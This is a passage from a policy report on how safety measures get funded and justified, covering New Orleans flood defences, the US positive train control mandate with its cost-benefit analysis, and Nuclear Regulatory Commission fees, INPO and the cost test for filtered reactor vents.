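The project was designed to withstand a storm that might strike once in 200 to 300 years. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), testimony from Congress's audit agency, reports that the Corps originally expected to finish in 1978 at a cost of $85 million. By early 2005 it expected to finish in 2015 at $738 million, though much of the cost increase came from inflation and design changes.

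The Corps first wanted to put gates in the passes that connect the Gulf of Mexico with Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city, to keep storm surges out of the lake. Residents and politicians worried about shipping, flooding on the far shore and damage to the lake. In 1977 a federal court stopped work on the gates until the Corps had properly studied their environmental effects. In 1985 the Corps abandoned the gates and chose higher levees along the lake. When the Dutch faced similar objections at the Eastern Scheldt, they paid for a more expensive barrier that addressed them.

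Money was also short. Local bodies had trouble raising their 30% share, and the federal budget for water projects stopped growing after 1980. Engineers became reluctant to propose anything that would raise the cost or delay completion, according to *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), a history commissioned by the Corps.

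The Army Corps of Engineers did not update the heights of the New Orleans defences after 1968, although Hurricane Camille in 1969 was stronger than the worst storm the planners had thought possible. In the early 1980s surveyors corrected their reference points to allow for 20 years of sinking land, but the Corps kept using the old ones because rebuilding the finished sections would have cost too much. As a result, many levees and walls ended up lower than their designers intended.

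### Gates, walls and shorter piles

The most important disagreement was about three canals that carry rainwater from the city to the lake. A storm can push lake water back up the canals. The Corps recommended gates at the mouths of two of them as the cheapest reliable protection. The Orleans Levee District wanted higher walls along the canals, so that the city could keep pumping rainwater out during a storm.

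The rules for sharing costs affected this choice. The Corps offered to pay 70% of the cost of the cheapest plan and nothing extra for walls. Suppose, with invented figures, that gates cost $20 million and walls $100 million. If the district chose walls, the Corps would have paid $14 million and the district $86 million. In 1992 Congress ordered the Corps to pay 70% of the actual cost instead, which would cut the district's bill in this example to $30 million.

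The Corps also saved substantially on the walls themselves when it decided in 1989, after a field test, that it could use shorter sheet piles, the steel sheets that engineers drive into the ground to hold up a floodwall. Woolley and Shabman found no sign that the engineers thought they were giving up safety, but also no evidence that anyone had fully studied how building many more miles of wall with shorter piles would affect the chance of a failure.

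When Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005, the project was 60% to 90% complete, depending on the area. Annual federal funding had fallen from about $15–20 million in the late 1990s to $5–7 million, although the Corps said it could spend $20 million in fiscal 2006. The storm left more than 1,600 people dead or missing along the Gulf Coast and caused almost $28 billion of direct flood damage in greater New Orleans.

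The canal walls that broke were in sections that the Corps had finished, so the missing money does not easily explain why they failed. In three places along two canals, the walls gave way before the water reached the top. Most other breaches happened where water came over the defences, so higher defences might have helped there. Woolley and Shabman doubt that the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if the Corps had completed and maintained it as planned.

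Woolley and Shabman also found that the Corps had no process or dedicated funding for checking whether the project still gave the protection Congress had authorised. The Corps's only regular report to Congress was an annual budget request, which listed how much of the construction was complete. By the early 1990s engineers in New Orleans knew in general terms that protection fell short, but Woolley and Shabman found no record that the engineers had formally told Corps headquarters, Congress or the levee boards before 2005. Regular reassessment, on a modest budget, could have given the city a reason to improve its evacuation plans, even if Congress had never paid for higher walls.

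### The levee boards and their other business

Local boards were responsible for maintaining the levees once the Corps had built them. The best known, in Orleans Parish (the equivalent of a county), also ran an airport and marinas and leased space to a casino boat. After Katrina, critics said these businesses had distracted the board from flood protection. Their criticism of its priorities had some merit, but the Corps had designed the canal walls, and the board's insistence on walls instead of gates contributed more to the flood than its businesses did.

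In 2006 the Louisiana legislature created two regional authorities, one on each side of the Mississippi, to coordinate levee maintenance, according to NOLA Ready, New Orleans's emergency office. The Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East, or FPA-East, took over the old boards' powers, and an independent committee vetted candidates for its board, including engineers. The reform was meant to keep politics and unrelated business away from the levees.

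The arrangement worked less well once a governor wanted more control. A 2024 law let Governor Jeff Landry choose the board's chair (FPA-East, *Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Four members resigned in early 2025, and three of them wrote that the new leadership had diminished "morale, readiness and focus on flood protection" (BGR, *New Orleans levee board members quit*). That July, the governor replaced the president he had appointed less than a year before (WRKF, 2025).

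*Levee authority in turmoil*, a journalist's timeline, reports that the budget for the authority's police rose by $3.7 million, or nearly 50%, in April 2025. In February 2026 the authority's engineering department had filled only 12 of its 18 posts. However, the legislature refused to abolish the nominating committee, so part of the 2006 reform survives.

### Who paid for the new defences

The rebuilding cost about $14.5 billion, according to The Lens' *With a huge bill about to come due state will ask feds* (2016). Claims Journal (2021) reported that under a 2009 agreement, the federal government paid the full cost of repairing the old system and finishing the structures authorised in 1965, while Louisiana owed 35% of the cost of new works.

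The state didn't have to start repaying for ten years. Its share was $1.1 billion, or about $3 billion with interest over 30 years. Congress agreed to forgive the interest if Louisiana repaid the whole sum by September 2023. Some legislators objected because their parishes had already paid towards their own levees, the Associated Press reported (2021). In March 2023 the state was on course to meet the deadline, according to PAR's *Tackling Our Debts* (2023).

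The new works include about $700 million worth of gates and pumping stations at the mouths of the three canals, according to Biz New Orleans' *FPA-East Names Director of Operations*. The pumps let the city close a canal and still drain its rainwater. This satisfies both sides of the old argument, but it cost far more than either was willing to pay before the flood.

Even so, the Corps designed the new system for a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. That amounts to a 26% chance of at least one such flood over a 30-year mortgage. Under the strictest of the old Dutch standards, the equivalent figure is 0.3%. The 1965 plan was officially more ambitious, since it was designed for a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years, but it relied on lower estimates of storm severity.

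Garret Graves, a Louisiana congressman and former chair of the state's coastal authority, called the new target "somewhat voodoo math" in the Sun Herald's *New Orleans is fortified, but as sea levels rise, is it enough?* Officials plan to spend about $3 million over three years studying how to raise the eastern side to a 200-year standard, but they have no guaranteed money for construction, according to Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026).

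### Who pays to keep them up

Routine maintenance depends on local property taxes, which Americans measure in mills. One mill is $1 for every $1,000 of a property's taxable value. The Lens published these figures for the three districts under FPA-East in the middle of the 2010s:

| District | Tax rate | Yearly revenue | Revenue per mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans, east bank | 11.67 mills | $30.5 million | $2.6 million |
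| East Jefferson | 3.91 mills | $8.8 million | $2.3 million |
| St. Bernard | 11.1 mills | $3.4 million | $0.3 million |

St. Bernard taxed itself almost as heavily as Orleans but collected about a ninth as much, because it has fewer people and less valuable property. Orleans and Jefferson had surpluses, but state law forbids spending one district's taxes in another, so they couldn't help St. Bernard the way Dutch water boards help one another with large projects.

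In 2015 FPA-East asked St. Bernard's voters for another 7.5 mills to maintain the levees built after Katrina. The increase would have raised about $2.5 million a year and cost the owner-occupier of a $100,000 house $18.75 a year after the usual exemption, according to Biz New Orleans' *Sizing Up Katrina Costs, St. Bernard Rejects Taxes*. Voters rejected it. The authority then said it would look for ways to do less there and repair only the most essential sections (Marshall, 2015, *St. Bernard residents could see flooding, higher insurance after tax rejection*). In August 2020 voters also rejected a separate 8-mill tax for drainage (FPA-East, 2020).

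The levees are sinking too, so maintaining them means raising them. In 2019 the Corps proposed $3.2 billion of work over 50 years, with state and local governments paying 35%, according to WWL-TV's *Army Corps recommends $3.2 billion levee protection plan for New Orleans*. The western part of the programme is now expected to cost $1.8 billion, according to Biz New Orleans' *West Bank Flood Authority Advances Levee Upgrades*. The local share of that would average $12.6 million a year, or about $50 a year for each of the 250,000 people the western part protects. The federal 65% depends on Congress appropriating money throughout the 50 years, which it did not do reliably for the 1965 project.

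### How far a disaster explains the spending

Disasters clearly prompted construction in both places. The Dutch government had known since 1940 that its dikes were weak, and Congress had a finished plan for New Orleans in 1962, but both acted only after a flood. The US federal government allocated $458 million to New Orleans in the 40 years after Hurricane Betsy, and spent many times that in little more than a decade after Hurricane Katrina, even after adjusting for inflation.

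But the effect can fade, as it did after Betsy. The hurricane helped win a quick authorisation, but four decades later the Corps still couldn't get $20 million a year to finish the work. The Dutch kept building for 44 years after their flood. One reason may be that most members of the Dutch parliament represent someone who needs a dike, while most members of Congress don't represent anyone in New Orleans. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, including much of its richest land.

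St. Bernard Parish is harder to reconcile with the idea that disaster makes people willing to pay. Katrina flooded nearly the whole parish, yet ten years later its voters rejected a tax of $18.75 a year to maintain their own levees. Voters elsewhere seem to overlook preparedness spending, but these voters couldn't have, because the tax was on the ballot. They may have distrusted the authority or thought the federal government should pay. Many were also still recovering from the flood, and a disaster can leave people with less money for protection even if it makes protection seem more valuable.

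The same storm hit Orleans and St. Bernard, and the same regional authority looks after their levees, yet Orleans had a surplus. This is mostly because its taxable property is worth more and the law keeps each district's money separate. Dutch upkeep seems more secure because a board can raise its tax without a referendum and share the cost of large repairs with richer areas. If Louisiana only removed the need for a referendum, St. Bernard's tax base would still be too small, whereas sharing revenue between districts would help even if its voters never approved a higher tax.

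A secure tax doesn't guarantee good maintenance either. FPA-East's extra $3.7 million for police was more than St. Bernard's whole levee tax had raised, though by law most of that money could not have gone to St. Bernard. Dutch voters can, at least in principle, remove a board that neglects its dikes, but New Orleans voters can only vote against the governor who appoints their board.

After floods in 2026, New Orleans residents may vote in the spring of 2027 on new fees for drainage equipment, according to WRNO's *New Orleans May Vote On New Drainage Fees Following Recent Floods* (2026). If recent flooding makes people more willing to pay for upkeep, this vote should be easier to win than the two in St. Bernard.

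## Automatic train braking in the United States: a safeguard that failed its cost test

New Orleans waited decades for the money to carry out a flood plan that Congress had approved. By contrast, Congress ordered American railroads to install positive train control, a system that brakes a train when the driver doesn't, even though its estimated costs were about 20 times its safety benefits. A federal agency that investigates accidents but has no power over the railroads had been asking for something like it since 1970.

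### How a train stops itself

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) explains how the system links a dispatching office, the track and the locomotive. Dispatchers send each train permission to travel as far as a certain point. Trackside units report what the signals show and the positions of the switches, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. A computer in the locomotive combines this information with the speed limits ahead and the train's position, which it gets from satellites or track sensors.

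The computer must also work out how much distance the train needs to stop. In the simplest case this is

v²/(2a)

where v is the speed and a is how quickly the brakes reduce it. Suppose that a passenger train is travelling at 60 miles an hour, or 27 metres a second, and its brakes reduce that by half a metre a second every second. It needs about 720 metres to stop. If the next red signal is two kilometres away, the computer does nothing. As the train gets closer the computer warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond it applies the brakes while there is still room. A heavy freight train that slows at 0.2 metres a second every second would need 1,800 metres. Real systems also leave a safety margin, so they may brake earlier than a skilled driver would, which can reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

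The system can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. In 2003, for example, a Chicago commuter train derailed after entering a 10-mile-an-hour zone at 68, injuring 47 people. But the system can't stop a train from hitting a car at a road crossing or a person walking on the track, and those accidents account for 95% of American rail deaths. It also can't prevent accidents caused by a cracked axle or an overheated wheel bearing.

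### From Darien to Chatsworth

Automatic braking was already decades old by 1970. Federal regulators began ordering railroads to install simpler versions in the 1920s, but after the Second World War they let struggling railroads remove many of these systems.

On 20 August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, responded in October 1970 with a recommendation it later described as the start of a 50-year campaign for positive train control. A sceptical columnist in Railway Age pointed out that the Board had asked the regulator only to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" where passenger trains meet other trains.

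In May 1987, after a collision near Boston injured 153 people, the Board made a much stronger request, asking the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), to require a system that would keep trains apart. In 1990 it put the idea on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements, where it stayed until the 2008 law. By 2021 the Board had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Trains (2021). It had issued 82 recommendations as a result, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

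The federal government did spend about $40 million on prototypes after 1994, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the law into effect. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had working systems on parts of its own network by 2002. But in 1994 and again in 2004, the FRA told Congress that the safety benefits were too small to justify requiring the equipment nationwide.

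Two accidents made that position harder to defend. In January 2005, a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, went through a switch set for a side track and hit a train parked there. A tank car broke open and released about 60 tons of chlorine, and nine people died. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and collided with a freight train, killing 25 people. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later.

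The speed is a little misleading, because both chambers had passed versions of the bill before Chatsworth. A House member had introduced it in May 2007, already with a requirement for positive train control. The crash helped get a final version through Congress, but legislators were already willing to act. James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, nevertheless said on the Board's 2021 webcast that it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress.

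### Twelve years to install it

The law gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install automatic braking on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The requirement covered 37 railroads and more than 60,000 miles of track. The railroads had to develop more than 20 major components, make them work across different companies' trains, and test them. By the end of 2012 they had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside units, but had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed the system.

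In 2013 only one of the four largest freight railroads expected to meet the deadline. Commuter railroads often had to wait for the freight companies whose tracks they used, and some had trouble obtaining radio frequencies. GAO warned that rushing could produce unreliable systems and advised Congress to let the FRA extend the deadline case by case.

In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at about twice the speed limit, and eight people died. Positive train control would have prevented it. Another deadly crash had helped pass the requirement for the system in 2008, but the railroads weren't ready to meet the deadline. Despite the Philadelphia derailment, Congress postponed the deadline that October to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions.

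By 2019 the Board wanted "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays", Board member Jennifer Homendy said in a statement reported by METRO Magazine. The railroads met the final deadline of 31 December 2020, according to NTSB (2021).

### What the regulator counted

The FRA had to write the rule that put the 2008 law into effect, and to estimate its costs and benefits even though it had no power to drop it. Its economist, Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis*, covered 20 years and discounted future sums at both 3% and 7% a year. These are the results at 3%:

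| Item | 20-year value |
|---|---|
| Trackside equipment | $2,903 million |
| Equipment on locomotives | $1,614 million |
| Central offices and development | $283 million |
| Maintenance | $8,406 million |
| **Total cost** | **$13,206 million** |
| Deaths avoided | $269 million |
| Injuries avoided | $204 million |
| Property damage avoided | $159 million |
| Delays, clean-up, evacuations and other losses avoided | $42 million |
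| **Total safety benefit** | **$674 million** |

The most important cost is maintenance, which Roskind put at 15% of the installed cost every year, or $816 million once the system was complete. The safety benefits in the same year would be $65 million, so even if the railroads had received all the equipment free, the benefits would have covered only 8% of the yearly upkeep.

The analysis based its estimate of the benefits on a list of 728 preventable accidents between 1988 and 2001, about 52 a year, which the regulator and the industry had compiled together. The Transportation Department's Volpe Center estimated that these accidents had cost an average of $64 million a year. In effect, the analysis credited the system with preventing all of them.

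It valued each life at $6 million, the department's figure at the time, which implies about four lives saved a year. That is close to the Board's record of 305 deaths in about 50 years, or six a year, though it looks low compared with the death toll at Chatsworth. According to GAO, all train accidents killed only about 10 people a year between 2003 and 2012, excluding trespassers and people killed at crossings.

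Some of the inputs were less convincing. An earlier Volpe study had valued a life at only $2.7 million, yet its total for the same accidents was just 8% lower. In its draft rule, the FRA had scaled up that study to estimate losses of $105 million a year. The Volpe Center then checked its work and stood by the lower figure.

The analysis also seems to have undercounted large evacuations. It valued an evacuated person's time at $15.21 an hour. About 5,400 people had to stay away from their homes near Graniteville for almost two weeks, which comes to roughly $27 million at that rate. The estimated benefit from avoiding evacuations over 20 years was $7 million. But correcting this would hardly affect the result, since costs exceeded benefits by more than $12 billion.

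GAO examined the analysis in 2013 and found that some of the data were up to 10 years old and of unclear quality. It didn't trust the precise figures but agreed that costs were likely to exceed benefits.

Roskind's central estimate of installation costs may well have been too low. Before discounting, it was $5.4 billion, and his high estimate was $9.4 billion. By 2013 the freight railroads' trade association expected its members to spend about $8 billion, and the commuter railroads' association expected its members to spend at least $2 billion. These forecasts came from groups that wanted more time, and were made seven years before the work ended, so they don't establish the final cost. But they suggest it was nearer to Roskind's high estimate than to his central one.

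### What would have made the rule pass

The table below changes one assumption at a time, using Roskind's figures.

| Change | Cost for each $1 of safety benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $19.60 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $21.70 |
| No discounting | About $18 |
| High cost estimate | $33.50 |
| Low cost estimate | $13.90 |
| Accident losses from the draft rule | About $12 |
| Lives and injuries worth twice as much | $11.50 |
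| Maintenance at 5% of installed cost a year | $11.30 |

The discount rate mattered a lot for Dutch dikes but makes little difference here, because most of the costs are spread over the same years as the benefits. Even if the value of lives and injuries were doubled and maintenance were cut to 5%, each dollar of benefit would still cost $6.60. With no other changes, a life would have to be valued at about $165 million, and injuries raised in proportion, for the benefits to equal the costs.

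The rule could also have been justified if there had been many more accidents to prevent. Its annualized costs were $883 million and its annualized benefits were $45 million, a gap of $838 million. At $6 million per death, the 25 deaths at Chatsworth come to $150 million. Leaving aside injuries, the system would have had to prevent between five and six more crashes of that size every year to close the gap.

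A supporter could reply that past accidents don't include the worst one possible. Suppose a chlorine tank car broke open in a city and killed 1,000 people, a loss of $6 billion. To justify its cost, the system would have to lower the yearly chance of such a disaster by 14 percentage points, which is implausible given that all 154 accidents on the Board's list killed 305 people in total. If the disaster killed 10,000, a reduction of 1.4 points would be enough, but the system would still have to prevent one such disaster about every 70 years. As with the state AI laws, small accidents alone hardly justify the cost, but train control costs far more, and there is a long accident record to check the risk against.

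### Savings that might have closed the gap

The FRA left out what it called business benefits. A railroad that knows exactly where its trains are might save fuel by pacing them, fit more of them on a line, and deliver freight more punctually. Better service could also attract freight from trucks, which have more accidents.

The regulator thought these gains might eventually be large enough for the system to pay for itself, but its two documents differ slightly on how soon. The published rule gives 18 years at a 3% discount rate and 24 years at 7%, while Roskind gives 20 and 25. They also differ on fuel. Roskind calculated a possible saving of $437.5 million, which is 5% of the $8.75 billion value of the 3.5 billion gallons of diesel used each year. The published rule has $3.5 billion of diesel and a saving of $175 million, apparently because someone mistook gallons for dollars.

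Even the larger saving would cover only about half the yearly gap. The rest would have to come mainly from moving freight off the roads, which the FRA thought could bring $744 million a year in highway safety benefits by 2022. Those benefits depended on railroads adding scheduling technology that at least two of them had already tried and failed to develop.

GAO agreed with leaving these benefits out of the total. It also found that the FRA had assumed positive train control would replace the existing signals, whereas nearly all the railroads were adding it on top of them. Railroads were also saving fuel by other means. One told GAO that its software already cut fuel use by 4% to 6%, and that linking it to positive train control might save another 1% or 2%. If every large railroad saved that additional 1% or 2%, the total would be about $90 million to $175 million a year.

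Railroads had a reason to play down these gains while arguing against a mandate. Some had begun installing the technology before the law required it, which the FRA took as a sign that they expected a profit. But *Positive Train Control*, an assessment from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asked why the government would need to require something that companies already wanted to buy. Most likely, the technology was profitable on a few busy lines but not on most others.

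### What else the money could have bought

Jerry Ellig, a researcher at the same centre, objected that Congress had imposed a $12.5 billion requirement without examining the alternatives. He found that the hearings and committee reports on the 2008 law contained no analysis of the problem's causes, other solutions or their costs and benefits. Legislators had received the FRA's earlier reports, though, so they could have known that the system failed the usual cost test. The law also specified the technology, which left the regulator little room to look for a cheaper way to prevent the same accidents.

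The opponents' best argument is that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. After subtracting the other benefits, the system cost about $286 million for each death it was expected to prevent. If a programme of crossing gates and fences could save a life for $10 million, the same yearly spending would save about 88 people instead of four. The $10 million is only an illustration, but a crossing programme would have to be far less efficient than that before train control became the better purchase. Most of the deaths happen at crossings and on the tracks, so there should be more lives to save there.

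Amtrak told the FRA that installing automatic braking on its quieter routes could take money away from track repairs, which address the leading safety risk on such lines, and might end some services. Passengers who then drove instead would probably be less safe. The FRA responded by letting passenger railroads apply to exempt up to about 1,900 miles of track, but it refused to return to an ordinary cost-benefit test for passenger lines.

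This argument is strongest for Amtrak and the commuter railroads, which depend on public money and have to choose between projects. It is weaker for the freight companies, because nobody was proposing to make them spend the same billions on crossings. Without the law, much of the money would probably have gone to shareholders or ordinary investment, and giving that up is a real cost but not equivalent to losing 88 lives a year.

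Congress may also have cared about who was being protected, which the test doesn't measure. A commuter can decide not to walk on the tracks but can't check whether the driver has seen a red signal. Many people think a railroad owes its passengers more protection than it owes trespassers. This could justify paying more than $6 million to save a passenger's life, though probably few voters would knowingly pay $286 million.

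### Looking for the crashes that didn't happen

The accident record since 2020 is a poor guide to whether the system works. The 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, which led officials to burn off toxic chemicals, followed the failure of an overheated wheel bearing. Automatic braking does not prevent accidents of this kind, so the derailment isn't evidence that the system failed.

A fair test of the equipment would count only preventable accidents on the equipped lines and compare their rate per million train miles before and after installation. With about 52 such accidents a year in the old data, a large fall should show up quickly. A change in deaths would take much longer to judge, because a few crashes account for many of them and several years with few deaths could be luck. Researchers would also have to allow for the decline in accident rates since 1980, which began well before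 the equipment was installed. Even complete success would confirm only the benefits that the FRA had already assumed, so it wouldn't by itself reverse the result of the cost test.

### A cheap investigator and an expensive brake

Congress funded the Safety Board throughout the decades when almost nobody would pay for the automatic train braking it recommended. In the 2010s the Board's budget was roughly $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American, which covered aircraft, ships, roads and pipelines as well as trains. The FRA estimated that positive train control alone cost nearly nine times as much each year.

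The difference in price is only part of the explanation. Taxpayers fund the Board, and its recommendations don't oblige railroads to spend anything, so the railroads could accept it, just as AI developers can support a testing centre that has no power to delay their models. The Board also doesn't have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost. The FRA can issue rules, but it has to justify them, and it couldn't justify one for automatic braking. Deborah Hersman, then the Board's chair, told Senate appropriators in 2014 that another long-standing recommendation to the FRA, for recorders in locomotive cabs, was also still open.

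The Board's persistence gave legislators who wanted to act after Chatsworth a specific remedy, supported by a list of earlier accidents. In the Senate debate on the bill, Carl Levin cited federal investigators who had said that a collision warning system could have prevented the crash. An investigator can influence a law in this way without any power of its own, but here the Board also helped promote a remedy whose cost it never had to justify.

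After Congress ordered railroads to install the equipment, the FRA needed enough staff to approve it. The railroads were spending billions of dollars on these systems, but they told GAO in 2013 that the FRA had too few people to verify field tests and certify them on time. The agency also feared a backlog if most railroads submitted their safety plans at once.

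## Nuclear power: a regulator paid for by the plants it regulates

A regulator can pay for the staff it needs by charging the companies that ask for its approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, charges applicants for its staff's time, at $337 an hour in 2026. It can order an owner to install equipment, and it can shut a plant down.

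### Who pays the $971.5 million

A 1952 law encourages federal agencies to charge for work that benefits a particular customer. In 1990 Congress went further and told the NRC to collect about 90% of its budget from the companies it regulates, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Who Pays for the NRC?* A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, raised the share to about 100%, apart from a list of excluded activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives these figures:

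| Source of money, fiscal 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Service fees, for licensing work and inspections | $188.2 million |
| Annual fees | $630.6 million |
| Taxpayers, for excluded activities | $152.6 million |
| **Total budget** | **$971.5 million** |

Each operating reactor owes an annual fee of $5.55 million, or $5.88 million including a charge for spent fuel and decommissioning, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the larger fee adds about 75 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If the electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the fee is less than 2% of revenue.

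Congress still sets the NRC's budget in an appropriations act every year, but the fees make that budget easier to approve because taxpayers cover only about 16% of it. The annual fees make up whatever the service fees don't bring in, so when a plant closes, the remaining plants have to pay more.

Steady funding hasn't guaranteed that the NRC keeps its staff. Its budget rose by $27.4 million in fiscal 2026, but the number of employees working directly on its main tasks was due to fall by about 121, mostly through a federal resignation programme and other voluntary departures. The hourly rate it charges rose by almost 6% because the agency's overheads were spread over fewer billable hours.

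### Capture, and the cost of getting in

Critics of fee funding worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But a plant owner has less leverage over the NRC than an AI developer has over an auditor it hires. The owner can't withhold the fee or choose the inspectors, and at least two inspectors work full-time at each plant.

Reactor owners have more influence as a group than individually. If Congress cut $100 million from the part of the budget that fees cover, owners would save about $1 million for each of the country's 90-odd reactors. If taxes covered that part instead, the same cut would save about 30 cents a person, which taxpayers would hardly notice. Fee funding therefore gives a few organised owners a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator, even though none of them can refuse to pay.

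The fees are harder on newcomers because a company with a new reactor design may have to pay for years of review before it sells any electricity. If the review takes 100,000 hours, the bill at the full rate is $33.7 million. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a lower rate for developers of advanced reactors, which the NRC has set at $154 an hour, so the same review would cost $15.4 million. Taxpayers cover the overheads that the lower rate leaves out, at a cost of $19.4 million in fiscal 2026.

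President Trump went further in May 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which presents nuclear power as a source of energy for artificial intelligence and other industries, directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a reactor. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* says that fixed caps on hourly fees should enforce such deadlines. The NRC adopted the caps in June 2026 but left the deadlines to a later rule.

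A cap protects an applicant from a slow or disorganised regulator, but it also gives the regulator's managers a financial reason to stop asking questions. If the NRC caps a bill at 20,000 hours and its engineers then find a problem that takes another 5,000 hours to resolve, the agency can't bill the applicant for the extra work, which would come to $770,000 at the reduced rate. Existing plants may pay for it through their annual fees, unless Congress adds the cost to the excluded activities. The caps took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether managers will stop asking questions.

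### An inspectorate owned by the utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The containment structure, a strong shell around the reactor, kept almost all the radioactive material inside. Later that year the electric utilities created a second overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they have funded through membership dues ever since. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities sat on its board. INPO has no legal power over the utilities.

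INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators from other utilities, who watch people at work for a couple of weeks and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. The team reports to the plant's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a grade that other chief executives see but the public doesn't. INPO also accredits training programmes, as its *Member Services* explains.

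The utilities agreed to this because an accident at one plant could close every plant. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The Price-Anderson Act reinforces this shared risk by requiring every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. The utilities also jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage. In 1979 most of them had regional monopolies, so they competed little for customers, and state regulators generally let them recover costs such as INPO's dues through electricity prices.

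A utility could still try to benefit from the industry's reputation while neglecting its own plant. The insurer discourages this by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can also shut a plant down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years with little effect, but its pressure worked much better once the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money. INPO's president sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

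The safety record improved a great deal after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO can't claim all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and owners earn more when their plants run without interruption. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that utility teams deserve "the bulk of the credit".

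Both overseers can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting the plant.

New companies still seem to find INPO membership worthwhile. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

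### The test for changing an existing plant

INPO can urge its members to do better, but only the NRC can force an owner to add equipment to an already licensed plant. The NRC calls such a change a backfit, and its backfit rule limits when it can require one. The change must substantially increase the protection of the public, and the NRC must show that this increase justifies the cost. The rule therefore gives owners some protection against new requirements imposed after they have invested.

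The rule has three exceptions. The NRC can skip the test when it needs to make a plant comply with its licence or existing rules, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or to redefine what counts as adequate. If the NRC decides that adequate protection requires a measure, it is not allowed to consider the cost. Whether a proposal succeeds can therefore depend on how the agency classifies it.

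Reactor vents show how much the classification matters. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Operators struggled to open the vents that would have relieved the rising pressure inside the containments, and hydrogen escaped and exploded. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of 31 US reactors with similar containments to install reliable vents. It treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection because they would help prevent a meltdown.

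The agency's staff then considered making the vents strong enough to work after a meltdown had begun, and also adding a filter to trap radioactive material before it reached the air. The staff didn't treat either step as necessary for adequate protection, reasoning that evacuation could limit the danger to people nearby, so both steps had to pass the cost test.

### What a filter was worth

The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, part of the staff's November 2012 proposal, starts with the chance of an accident in which the vents would matter. The staff's best estimate was 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year. Over the 25 years left on the average licence, this gives about a 1.5% chance of at least one such accident among the 31 reactors.

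The staff then valued the radiation that people would avoid. They measured it in person-rem, which is the dose to each person added up over everyone exposed. After allowing for the small chance of an accident, the expected dose to the public was 10.2 person-rem a year per reactor without the new equipment and 2.0 with a filter. The value of the reduction is

D × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

where D is the yearly reduction in dose, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years left. The NRC priced each person-rem at $2,000. With a D of 8.2, the filter saves $16,400 a year. Over 25 years at a discount rate of 3%, the last part of the formula comes to about 17.6, so the total is about $290,000.

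The other benefits were mostly avoided damage to property.

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public radiation dose avoided | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' radiation dose avoided | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property damage avoided outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property damage avoided at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$777,000** | **$1,339,000** |
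| **Total cost** | **$2,027,000** | **$16,127,000** |

Installing the filtered vent would cost $15 million and maintaining it another $1.1 million, or about $12 for each dollar of benefit. The stronger vent alone would cost $2.60 for each dollar of benefit. Train control cost even more than the filtered vent, at almost $20 for each dollar of benefit.

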